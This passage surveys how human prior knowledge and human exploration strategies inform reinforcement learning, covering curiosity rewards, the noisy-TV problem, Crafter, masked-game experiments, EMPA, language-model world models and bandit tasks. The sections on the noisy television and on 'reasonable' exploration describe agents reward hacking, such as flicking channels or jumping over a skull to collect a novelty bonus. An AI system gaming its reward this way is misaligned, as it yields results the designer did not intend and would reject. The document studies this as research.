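# Human priors and human exploration strategies in reinforcement learning

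## Background on reward, exploration and prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numbers that score the results. The program isn't shown the right answers, so it has to try actions to find out which ones score well, and most of the actions it could try are useless. Exploration is how it chooses what to try. People need far fewer attempts. According to *Unlocking Exploration* (Le, Nguyen and Do, 2024), leading programs need billions of trial actions on hard Atari video games, while a moderately skilled person needs a few hours of play. This is partly because people already know a great deal, such as that keys open doors, and it may also be because they look for particular kinds of experience. Yuqing Du's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Human-Centric Reward Design* (2023), draws on both ideas to design better rewards.

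### Reward, and why random trial fails

The learning program is the agent. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the task reward is the number the designer attaches to success. Suppose an agent starts in a small building with eight possible actions: move in any of four directions, pick up, put down, open, wait. A key lies in one room and a locked exit in another. Getting out earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The agent learns to maximise the discounted return,

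G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, leaving on the tenth action is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the outset. Leaving on the twentieth is worth about 0.14. Discounting therefore favours the short route, once the agent has found a route at all.

Finding a way out is the hard part. If only one sequence of ten actions leads out, an agent that chooses randomly among eight actions at each step finds it with probability (1/8)¹⁰, about one in 1.07 billion, and would take over ten billion actions on average to succeed once. Every attempt until then scores 0, so the learning algorithm has no reason to prefer one attempt to another. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

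Real environments are usually easier to explore, because many action sequences lead to the same place, but they are often still too hard for random exploration. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and dodges traps across 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. In a companion paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent trained only on a single reward at the far end of a nine-room 3D maze did not reach the goal in any trial.

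The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. This works when one or two random actions are enough to reveal something better, but it does badly when the agent needs a long run of them. With ε = 0.1 and eight actions, the chance of taking ten particular actions in a row, when the agent rates a different action highest at each step, is (0.1/8)¹⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁹.

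### Rewards for exploring

The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, an extra payment for exploring that does not depend on success at the task. The agent then maximises

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

with β setting how much exploring counts. The oldest kind of intrinsic reward pays for novelty by counting. If the agent has been in situation s a total of N(s) times, it receives 1/√N(s) or 1/N(s) for being there again, so rare places pay more. Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world as images, since it hardly ever meets exactly the same image twice. Three substitutes for counting recur in the research on human and machine exploration.

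Burda and colleagues' random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on the images the agent has met so far. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which is small for familiar scenes and large for unfamiliar ones. On Montezuma's Revenge the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without the intrinsic reward and 4,753 for an average human player. Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames of play, so the higher score doesn't show better sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs fewer interactions to learn. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), RND also depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and its reward fades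 as the predictor improves on all images.

NovelD pays only for crossing from the familiar into the new. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, first published it under that earlier name. For a step from s to s′ the reward is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0),

and the agent collects it only on its first visit to s′ in an episode (one play-through from start to finish). Stepping from a room it has entered 1,000 times into one it has never seen pays 0.999, and stepping back pays nothing. In practice RND's prediction error stands in for 1/N. Zhang and colleagues designed the rule against a specific failure of ordinary count rewards, which draw the agent down the longest corridor until that corridor's reward runs out while other corridors go unexplored. Their agent solved the 12 hardest puzzles in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. The rival methods scored zero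 on half of them.

Active pre-training (APT) rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) trained an encoder that compresses each image into a short vector. The reward grows with the average distance between the new vector and its nearest neighbours in a sample of past experience. An agent that maximises this reward spreads its visits as evenly as it can across states that the encoder represents differently. The agent first trains for a long phase without any task reward and is then given the real task.

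### The noisy television

Some environments never run out of novelty. For example, an agent that earns reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next will stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame and so keeps earning reward. This is called the noisy TV problem, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's first experiments with artificial curiosity in 1991.

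The noisy-television problem began as a thought experiment, which Burda and colleagues tested by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. The same problem can arise without a television. In the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, and averaged 400 points. The game had been set to repeat actions at random, so at the threshold the agent could not predict which room its next step would leave it in, and it kept receiving reward for the resulting errors.

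RND avoids that trap because its target network gives a fixed output for each image. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025; this is Wan Du, not the thesis author) still regard the general problem as open. They distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not, and argue that most methods need either strong assumptions or a huge amount of experience to tell the two apart. Their reward is learning progress, which is the expected error of an earlier version of the agent's model minus the error of the current version. Static yields no learning progress, so its expected reward is zero. They based the idea on evidence that people track their own learning progress when they explore.

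Better training does not remove the difficulty if the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, studied a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, which is the only fact the agent has to learn, but it leaves the display switched off. The display shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. They proved that the optimal policies under a count reward (over a long enough run), under two prediction-based rewards and under empowerment (a measure of the agent's control over what happens next) all choose the display.

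Even without noise, an agent can be distracted by trivial novelty. Du points out that an agent in a house could keep listing new arrangements of the furniture. Because the way furniture moves is learnable, a method that filters out static may not filter them out. The agent's record of what it has seen and predicted does not show which discoveries people would care about.

Some evidence seems to count against this worry. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no game score, and the agents collected more points than random play in about 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded images. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that game designers lay out levels to lead a curious player onward. If that is right, human knowledge was already built into the levels, and the good results may not carry over to places that nobody designed for exploring.

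### Crafter

Several of the experiments that compare people with agents, or give agents human knowledge, use Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 cells with grassland, lakes, forests and caves. The player sees only an area nine cells wide and seven high. The player can choose from 17 actions and has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

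What makes the game useful here is its tree of 22 achievements. Some, such as drinking water, need no preparation. Others form a chain:

- wood makes a table, and a table and more wood make a wooden pickaxe
- the wooden pickaxe digs stone, which makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace
- the stone pickaxe digs iron, and iron, coal and wood make an iron pickaxe next to the table and furnace
- the iron pickaxe digs a diamond.

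The diamond is at the bottom of a hierarchy that *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as up to eight levels deep. The agent receives a task reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, +0.1 for each health point it gains, and −0.1 for each one it loses. Researchers can also withhold the reward and use the achievements only to see what an agent does on its own.

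Hafner summarised performance in a score, S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1, where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the player unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives weight to rare achievements, so going from no diamonds to one in a hundred episodes raises the score more than collecting wood slightly more often. Human experts scored 50.5 per cent. With a budget of one million steps, the best agent trained on the task reward scored 10.0. RND trained on its novelty reward alone scored 2.0, only slightly above random play at 1.6.

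The 2021 gap between experts and agents has since closed. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), a trained policy outperformed the human expert on all 22 achievements. However, when Du tested newcomers and agents in Crafter, the agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions to unlock a similar number of achievements. Du's versions of the game differ from the original, which matters when comparing figures. For human players, Du removed some actions so that the controls would fit on a gamepad, which made five achievements impossible, including collecting a diamond. For a study of ELLM, a method in which a language model suggests goals, Du replaced the general "do" action with specific ones such as "eat zombie", so agents could attempt many actions that made no sense.

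### Direct and indirect human input

If an agent cannot learn from its own experience what is worth finding out, people have to supply that information. Du distinguishes two ways to do this. The first is direct input, which is a person's response to particular behaviour, such as a demonstration of how to do the task, a rating of an attempt, a choice between two attempts, or a label for whether the robot inserted the gear. Good demonstrations are laborious to collect, and an agent that imitates them can fail in situations they didn't cover. A reward model trained on ratings is often accurate only for the tasks and conditions that the raters saw.

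Indirect input is general knowledge about people, which a designer can use without asking anyone about the task at hand. Du's thesis uses it both to help people, assuming that they like to keep control of their situation, and to explore. For exploration, the designer can draw on two kinds of knowledge. The first is what people know, called human priors, such as that trees give wood, lava kills, and a vase does not belong in the kitchen sink. The second is how people explore, meaning the quantity their behaviour tends to increase when nobody has set them a goal. This could be novelty, information gain (how much an experience reduces uncertainty about how the world works) or something else. Du treats the two as complementary because knowledge alone gives an agent no reason to go anywhere. A prior can fail by being wrong about a new world, while an exploration objective can fail even if it describes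 people accurately, because an agent without their knowledge may be drawn to a noisy television.

### What "reasonable" can mean

Researchers hope that agents will explore in ways people find reasonable. That could mean at least three things, and each must be measured separately.

Human-like exploration could mean that the agent pursues goals people would call sensible. Du asks that goals be diverse, respect common sense (chopping a tree, not drinking it) and fit the context (chopping a tree only when one is in view). A researcher can check a list of goals against these criteria and report the share that pass.

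It could also mean that the behaviour looks human. This can be tested by comparing agents with recorded human play on which achievements they unlock, in what order, how much of the map they cover, and whether they try many things or push deep into one. Similarity to human play is a weaker guide to good behaviour than it sounds, because people differ in what they think the goal is. When Du's participants were asked afterwards what the point of Crafter was, their answers included having fun, killing the skeletons and not dying.

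Finally, it could mean the absence of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject. An agent that flicks through television channels to collect its curiosity reward is reward hacking. Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of success that the agent is not trained on, such as Crafter's achievements when they carry no reward.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their random network distillation (RND) agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest it did this because such dangerous moments were rare in its past experience. The behaviour is hardly a sensible goal and comes close to hacking the exploration bonus, but a bored human player might well do the same.

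## What people know before they play, and how to build it into an agent

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied what people know before they play a game by removing the hints in its pictures and measuring how much worse people did. The first test used a very simple game. Forty people finished the original in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played it with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. An agent that earned intrinsic reward for curiosity took roughly four million actions on each version, so the pictures made little difference to it.

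### Hiding what players know

The main experiment used a larger game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves a small figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and a pink slime, picks up a key, and takes it to a door. Any fatal mistake restarts the game. Dubey and colleagues told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was. They recruited a different group of 120 people online for each version. The underlying structure, the reward and the shortest route to the door were the same in every version.

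| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Odd ladders | Ladders look normal but need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden | Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | Textures fill the empty space, so players can't see where to stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
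| Meaning reversed | Slime and spikes look like coins and ice cream; the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity hidden | Affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden | Meaning hidden, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these hidden | Meaning, affordances, similarity and objects together | over 20 | about 40 | 9 times the original |

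In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Because they knew what a key is for, players of the original game could tell which events would lead to reward before they had received any. Knowledge of physics and of the controls mattered too. Players took close to three minutes when the screen was turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, and about as long when the arrow keys worked in reverse.

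With all the visual knowledge hidden, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. The average time probably understates the difficulty because it leaves out people who quit.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth visiting, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Next come the meaning of objects and their affordances (what a player can stand on or climb), and last is knowledge of how to handle particular objects. The evidence for first place is stronger than for second. The version that hid objects also hid their meaning, and took players 3.4 minutes longer than the one that hid only meaning. The version that hid similarity also hid affordances, and took 2.9 minutes longer than the one that hid only affordances, the same increase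 that hiding affordances had added to the original game. The four increases sum to 11.7 minutes, so hiding all four kinds of knowledge would bring the total to 13.5 minutes if the effects simply added up. People actually took over 20, so they seem to make up for the loss of one kind of knowledge by relying on the others.

A redrawn screen might also just be harder to see. To check this, the researchers trained a curiosity-driven agent on altered versions of the small game from their first trial, because agents could not solve the large one. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances had no significant effect on the agent, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of interactions it needed. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional neural network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so already treats similar-looking things alike. If so, the network's design gave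 the agent one of the priors that people have. These averages cover five successful runs per version and leave out any that failed.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) ran the same kind of test on a pretrained vision-language model, which learns from images and text. The model scores an agent's stored experiences to decide which ones the agent should learn from most. The experimenters altered the images given to the model, for instance by drawing keys as lava, but left the agent's own view unchanged. The agent then learned more slowly and succeeded less often. Abstract textures had a similar effect. The model had helped because it recognised keys and doors, much as the human players had.

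### Where the priors come from

Babies expect objects to move as connected, bounded wholes from about two months. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months. They come to recognize individual objects rapidly at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that this order roughly matches their ranking, so the knowledge that develops first is also the most useful in the game. The match is suggestive, but it compares results from one game with ages from separate studies.

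Some developmental psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke, argue that infants start with core knowledge, a few separate systems for thinking about objects, agents, number and space. The object system includes expectations such as that objects are bounded wholes. The agent system treats people and animals as acting to reach goals, and the other two deal with rough quantities and the layout of the surroundings. Alison Gopnik gives a different account in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), arguing that detailed built-in knowledge suits animals such as chickens, which are competent early and mature fast. She thinks humans' unusually long, protected childhood gives them time to search widely and learn most of what they later rely on. For someone building an agent, the dispute is about how much knowledge to build in rather than leave the agent to learn.

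Adults can also pick up a new prior within an hour. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, asked 14 students to play farmers who plant crops on different planets. On fertile planets most crops tended to pay, and on infertile ones few did. The students rated how likely each crop was to pay, including crops they had never seen. The researchers modelled the estimate for crop i as

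(Rᵢ + ρb) / (Cᵢ + ρ),

where Cᵢ is how often the student has seen the crop planted, Rᵢ is how often it paid, b is the planet's general fertility and ρ is how alike the crops on one planet are. The full model also learns b from all the crops seen so far. Suppose ρ is 5. On a planet with b = 0.75, an untried crop starts at 0.75 and falls to about 0.63 after one failure. On a planet with b = 0.25, it starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.21.

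The students rated new crops higher on planets with better records. This model predicted the ratings better than two alternatives, one that started every new crop at zero and one that started every new crop at the same positive value. The second alternative resembles a fixed novelty bonus, so the result is evidence against the idea that people find everything new equally attractive.

In a second experiment, 15 students chose between a changing crop and a reference crop that they knew paid half the time. They were more likely to try a new crop on planets where earlier crops had paid well. Even where those crops had paid only 20 per cent of the time, students chose the new one in over 40 per cent of cases, so they still had some general liking for novelty. They also explored less as they learned more about a planet. Gershman and Niv suggest that such priors speed up the search for good options,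 though both experiments were small.

### EMPA, an agent that infers the rules

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built some of this knowledge into the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA). EMPA infers the rules of a game from what it observes, looks for events that would resolve its uncertainty, and plans by simulating the game.

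EMPA expresses the rules in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small programming language for Atari-style games. A description of a game has three parts:

- object classes, with how each one moves (it may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something)
- interaction rules, which give the effect when an object of one class touches an object of another, such as pushing, destroying or picking up
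- endings, which say that the player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero.

An interaction rule can have a condition, such as letting the player through a door only while holding a key. Objects cannot affect each other at a distance. Even with these restrictions, a game with ten object classes has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions.

To choose among them, EMPA uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a description θ, given the states s and actions a so far, is

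p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ).

The first term on the right measures how well the description predicts what happened. The second is the prior probability, which is the same for every description, so EMPA favors no game in advance. Its human knowledge therefore lies in what the language can express.

The prediction term splits into parts for movement, contacts and endings, so the agent can learn each separately. For contacts, a description scores 1 − ε at each step if it explains every event that happened and every event it predicted did happen. Otherwise it scores ε, a small number. If ε were 0.01, one unexplained collision would make a description 99 times less likely relative to one that fit that step. In practice, EMPA keeps only the best current rule for each pair of classes. When a rule fails, the agent adds the smallest condition that would explain the exception. If a door that used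 to block the player now opens, the new condition might be that the player has a key.

Ideally, the agent would explore by choosing the actions with the highest expected information gain. EMPA can take a shortcut because its language assumes that objects of the same class always behave the same way on contact. One touch reveals almost everything about a pair of classes, so the agent aims to bring together every pair it hasn't yet seen touch. This rule gives it no lasting reason to seek out a randomly moving object. When the player picks something up, EMPA resets the goals that involve the player, since a key might change what happens at a wall or a door. It also tries to remove every object of a class once it learns that it can, in case that ends the game.

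The planner takes the most probable description and simulates what different actions would lead to, following the most promising branch first. It scores each imagined state with

V = R_G + R_SG + R_GG.

In a game that the player wins by collecting diamonds, R_G rewards winning, R_SG rewards having fewer diamonds left, and R_GG rewards being near the next one. The planner drops imagined states that contain nothing new compared with the rest of the search. It plans again if the player or a nearby dangerous object ends up somewhere unexpected.

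In the game Zelda, for instance, EMPA first watches how the spiders move and then heads for one object of each kind. Within several dozen steps it has learned that walls block movement and spiders kill. After a few hundred steps it picks up the key, then returns to things it has already touched to see whether they now behave differently. The only change it finds is that touching the door now wins the level. On the next level, which has a new layout, it can immediately plan a route to the key and door.

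### How EMPA compared with people

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each one. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, so neither people nor agents could tell from its picture what an object was for. The measure was learning efficiency,

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

A player who finished all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps would score 0.005. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games and exceeded it on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a more advanced related method, did no better on average. In Bait, a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in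 under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two and had not solved the other three after a million.

EMPA also made mistakes similar to people's. Both touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while Double DQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times. But people tended to stick with the first way of winning they found. EMPA had no prior that games usually have only one, so it sometimes kept looking for more.

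The comparison favours EMPA in some respects. It counts actions, not thinking time, and the games waited for the agent to move but not for people. The planner could take up to 24 hours per game. EMPA also received a list of objects with their classes and positions instead of an image, which gave it the two priors that mattered most in the masked-game experiments. It knew in advance which object it controlled and which objects were walls. Tsividis and colleagues accept that the deep learning agents were not built to use such knowledge, and present the gap as a measure of how much that knowledge helps.

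The EMPA paper also tests versions of the agent with parts removed. When random epsilon-greedy actions replaced the contact goals, the agent failed badly at games where it had to do several things in order, such as fetching a key or crossing a busy road, before it could discover how to win. Removing the subgoals, the distance scores or the pruning of familiar states left it unable to win a single level of some games. These weakened versions failed about as often as Double DQN. EMPA therefore needed a good way to explore and plan as well as the right language for the rules.

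The main objection is that people had written all this structure by hand for one family of games. *WorldLLM* (2025) notes that most theory-based methods depend on a hand-crafted set of possible theories, while ordinary deep reinforcement learning usually needs no expert knowledge. The objection is especially strong for EMPA because the test games were themselves written in VGDL, so the agent could nearly always express the correct rules.

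Tsividis and colleagues reply that they wanted to model how people learn with the knowledge they already have, not how intelligence might arise from nothing. They say EMPA could work out which objects are walls and which one it controls, but this would take more computation. They also expect that other systems could learn similar priors instead of having them built in. They agree with the critics' central point that nobody knew whether the approach would work in environments that fit its language less well, and they propose a richer language and more general methods for writing programs.

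### Language models that write the rules

Large language models have since made that proposal practical. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduced TheoryCoder, which describes a game in Python, a general programming language, instead of VGDL. At first, the program predicts that nothing ever changes. The agent makes some random moves and sends the cases the program got wrong to a language model, which rewrites the program to fix the errors. A person still had to supply the planner with abstract actions such as "open door".

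In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) removed much of that work. In their system, TheoryCoder-2, the language model also writes the abstract actions, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it has. One planner puts these actions in order, and a second finds the individual moves that carry them out. In the BabyAI grid worlds, the system used about 8,600 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to learn to pick up a key and 33,000 to learn to unlock a door. It then needed only about 2,000 to 2,500 for each of three larger levels that combined the two skills. For two of these levels, it was the only system tested that solved both.

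TheoryCoder-2 still needs people to supply a text description of the objects on the screen, a statement of the goal and a toy example of an abstract action. Ahmed and colleagues once listed open doors and closed doors as two different kinds of object, and the language model wrote code in which open doors disappeared. Listing a door as one object that could be open or closed fixed the problem. The designer still had to do part of the work of deciding what counts as an object, which is the most valuable prior for human players.

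Other systems differ in how they divide up and check the rules. *One Life to Learn* (2025) has a language model write many small laws, each covering one game mechanic with a condition and an effect. *Mind-Studio* (2026) produces several complete programs and keeps the one that best predicts recorded play the language model has not seen. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) returned to VGDL and asked language models to recover the rules of nine games from recordings. The results were usually closer to the true rules when the model set out what caused what before writing the code, and this method won up to 81 per cent of blind comparisons. The recordings already existed, so the experiment tested inference but not exploration.

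The gains in sample efficiency can be very large. *Memento 3* (2026) keeps a language model's guesses in a rulebook, tests them against new observations and turns them into code. It reached the maximum score of 21 on a video game after 9,504 frames. The model-based deep learning systems it was compared with had a budget of 400,000 frames, about 42 times as many. Written rules can also make better use of what a language model knows. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model that had been told the rules of Connect Four wrote a program. Combined with a standard search method, the program beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

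Newer language models can also do well without writing a program. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave VGDL games to models that reason in text before each move, and compared them with 32 people. Players had to discover the rules themselves, as in the 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3. People solved 75 per cent of the levels, the best language model 65 per cent, EMPA 64 per cent and Double DQN 28 per cent. Most of the language models also came closer than EMPA to the number of steps people took to win a level for the first time.

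These language models had no hand-written list of possible rules, but their instructions included a general description of grid-world games and hints about discovering rules. Botos and colleagues also note that they could not control for what the models had learned in training. The prior knowledge now comes mostly from human writing, which is easier to obtain than a new rule language for each family of games but harder to inspect.

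### When priors get in the way

Strong expectations save time only when they are right. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The game was designed to make this reasonable assumption fail, but an agent with the same priors would have missed the hidden rewards too.

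Psychologists have studied this problem with a machine that switches on when someone puts certain blocks on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one of these special blocks is enough, while a conjunctive rule requires several of them together. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* explains that testing one block at a time works well under a disjunctive rule but doesn't reveal which blocks are special under a conjunctive one. Suppose a player knows that two of four blocks are special, but not which two or which rule applies. There are twelve possibilities, six pairs under each rule. If the rule is disjunctive, testing each block alone identifies the pair. If it is conjunctive, no block switches the machine on by itself, and all six pairs remain possible after the four tests.

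Adults tend to assume the disjunctive rule. In experiments by Christopher Lucas and colleagues in 2014, preschool children readily worked out the conjunctive rule from a demonstration that supported it, while adults often missed it. Later studies found the same weakness in adults across cultures and social backgrounds. Gopnik attributes this to a difference in how widely people search for ideas. Adults make small changes to what they already believe, which is quick and usually good enough. Children are readier to jump to an unlikely idea on little evidence, so they waste more time on wrong ideas but can find a right one far from where they started. Researchers have since looked for a similar difference between children and adults playing Crafter.

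The adult weakness is smaller when adults can experiment for themselves. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults a version of the task with four objects. A third ran their own tests, a third watched someone else's, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead. Under the conjunctive rule, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests picked out exactly the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched and 12 per cent of those who proposed tests but saw another person's results. Proposing tests evidently helps little unless people see the results of those tests.

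Letting adults experiment freely did not entirely remove their difficulty with the conjunctive rule. Of the 51 adults who ran their own tests under each rule, 48 identified both the objects and the rule correctly in the disjunctive case, and 34 did in the conjunctive case. The conjunctive rule is inherently harder to identify because each test tends to rule out fewer possibilities. The study did not include children, so it can't show whether adults who experiment do as well as children.

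*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that agents built on language models, much like adults, reliably identified disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Samiei and colleagues tested six models, with 24 trials for each rule. GPT-5, the strongest of them, was fully correct in all 24 disjunctive trials and 22 conjunctive ones, a better rate than the average adult's. DeepSeek's reasoning model also got all 24 disjunctive trials right, but only 8 of the conjunctive ones. An agent that takes its priors from a language model may therefore share adults' difficulty with conjunctive rules, although the GPT-5 result suggests that stronger models can largely overcome it.

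## What drives human exploration

A player who knows what keys and doors are for still has to decide where to look first and what to try when nothing obvious is left to do. Psychologists explain such decisions with an exploration objective, a quantity that people act to increase. They have tested several candidates, many borrowed from reinforcement learning. Different experiments support different objectives, partly because each task can detect only some of them.

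### Choosing between slot machines

In the simplest experiments, people choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. Playing the less familiar machine may cost them money now, but it provides information that could be useful later.

In directed exploration, the player adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's score,

score = μ + wσ,

where μ is the estimated average payout, σ is the player's uncertainty about that estimate (its standard deviation), and w sets the size of the bonus. The player chooses the machine with the higher score. Computer scientists call programs that use this rule upper confidence bound algorithms.

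In random exploration, uncertainty makes choices more variable without favouring the unfamiliar machine. Thompson sampling does this by drawing one plausible average payout for each machine and choosing the machine with the higher draw. If the player's beliefs follow normal distributions, the probability of choosing machine A over machine B is

P(A) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two estimates are the same.

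Suppose machine A has an estimated payout of 2 and an uncertainty of 1, while B has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 3. With w = 1.5, the directed rule scores them 3.5 and 4.5 and picks B. Thompson sampling picks A 74 per cent of the time. If both uncertainties increase by 3, the directed rule still picks B by the same margin, because it depends on the difference in uncertainty. Thompson sampling depends on total uncertainty, so it now picks A only 61 per cent of the time.

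*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that the distinction is less clear with more than two machines. If two well-known machines each pay about 1 and a barely known third machine has an estimated payout of 0.9, Thompson sampling picks the third machine nearly half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time.

As late as 2012, *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* described the evidence that people seek uncertainty as mixed. This is hard to test partly because people soon favour the machine that pays better, so the one they know least about usually also looks worse. Someone who likes information but dislikes low payouts may then seem indifferent to information.

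*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) separated the two kinds of exploration with a design called the Horizon task. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each game, and the player then has either one free choice or six. In some games, one machine is played once and the other three times, so choosing the less-played machine gives more information. In the others, each machine is played twice, so neither is more informative, and choosing the one that has paid less suggests randomness. Information is useless to a player with only one choice left, so any extra exploration in the longer games must serve later choices. When people had six choices, they chose the more informative machine more often, and their choices were also more variable.

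Later experiments suggest that directed and random exploration are separate strategies. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* found that magnetic stimulation of one region at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how steeply people discount later rewards was related only to directed exploration. Random exploration is harder to identify, because a choice may look random only when the researcher's model leaves out something the player was responding to. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) addresses this problem.

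Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, put both strategies into one formula,

P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU),

where V = μ_A − μ_B is the difference in estimated payout, RU = σ_A − σ_B is the relative uncertainty and TU = √(σ_A² + σ_B²) is the total. A positive w₂ means that the player leans towards the less familiar machine whichever one looks better. A positive w₃ means that the player follows the estimates more closely as total uncertainty falls, as in Thompson sampling. In one experiment, one machine paid a fixed amount and the other varied. In another both varied, and 44 people each played 20 games of ten choices. Fitting the formula to their choices showed that people mix directed and random exploration.

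People sometimes avoid the less familiar option, even when information is all they can gain. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants chose among four tables, each with two decks of blue and orange cards, and drew cards to learn how the decks differed before a test. They sometimes avoided the tables they knew less about, even though this meant they gained information more slowly, so an uncertainty bonus alone cannot explain their choices.

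### Looking several steps ahead

Playing a slot machine does not open up new options, so a player can find the least explored machine by counting plays. In a building, however, a door that someone has opened ten times may lead to a wing full of unopened doors. In a doctoral thesis, *Exploration in Complex Environments*, Fox (2023) tested whether people take into account the unexplored options that a choice can lead to.

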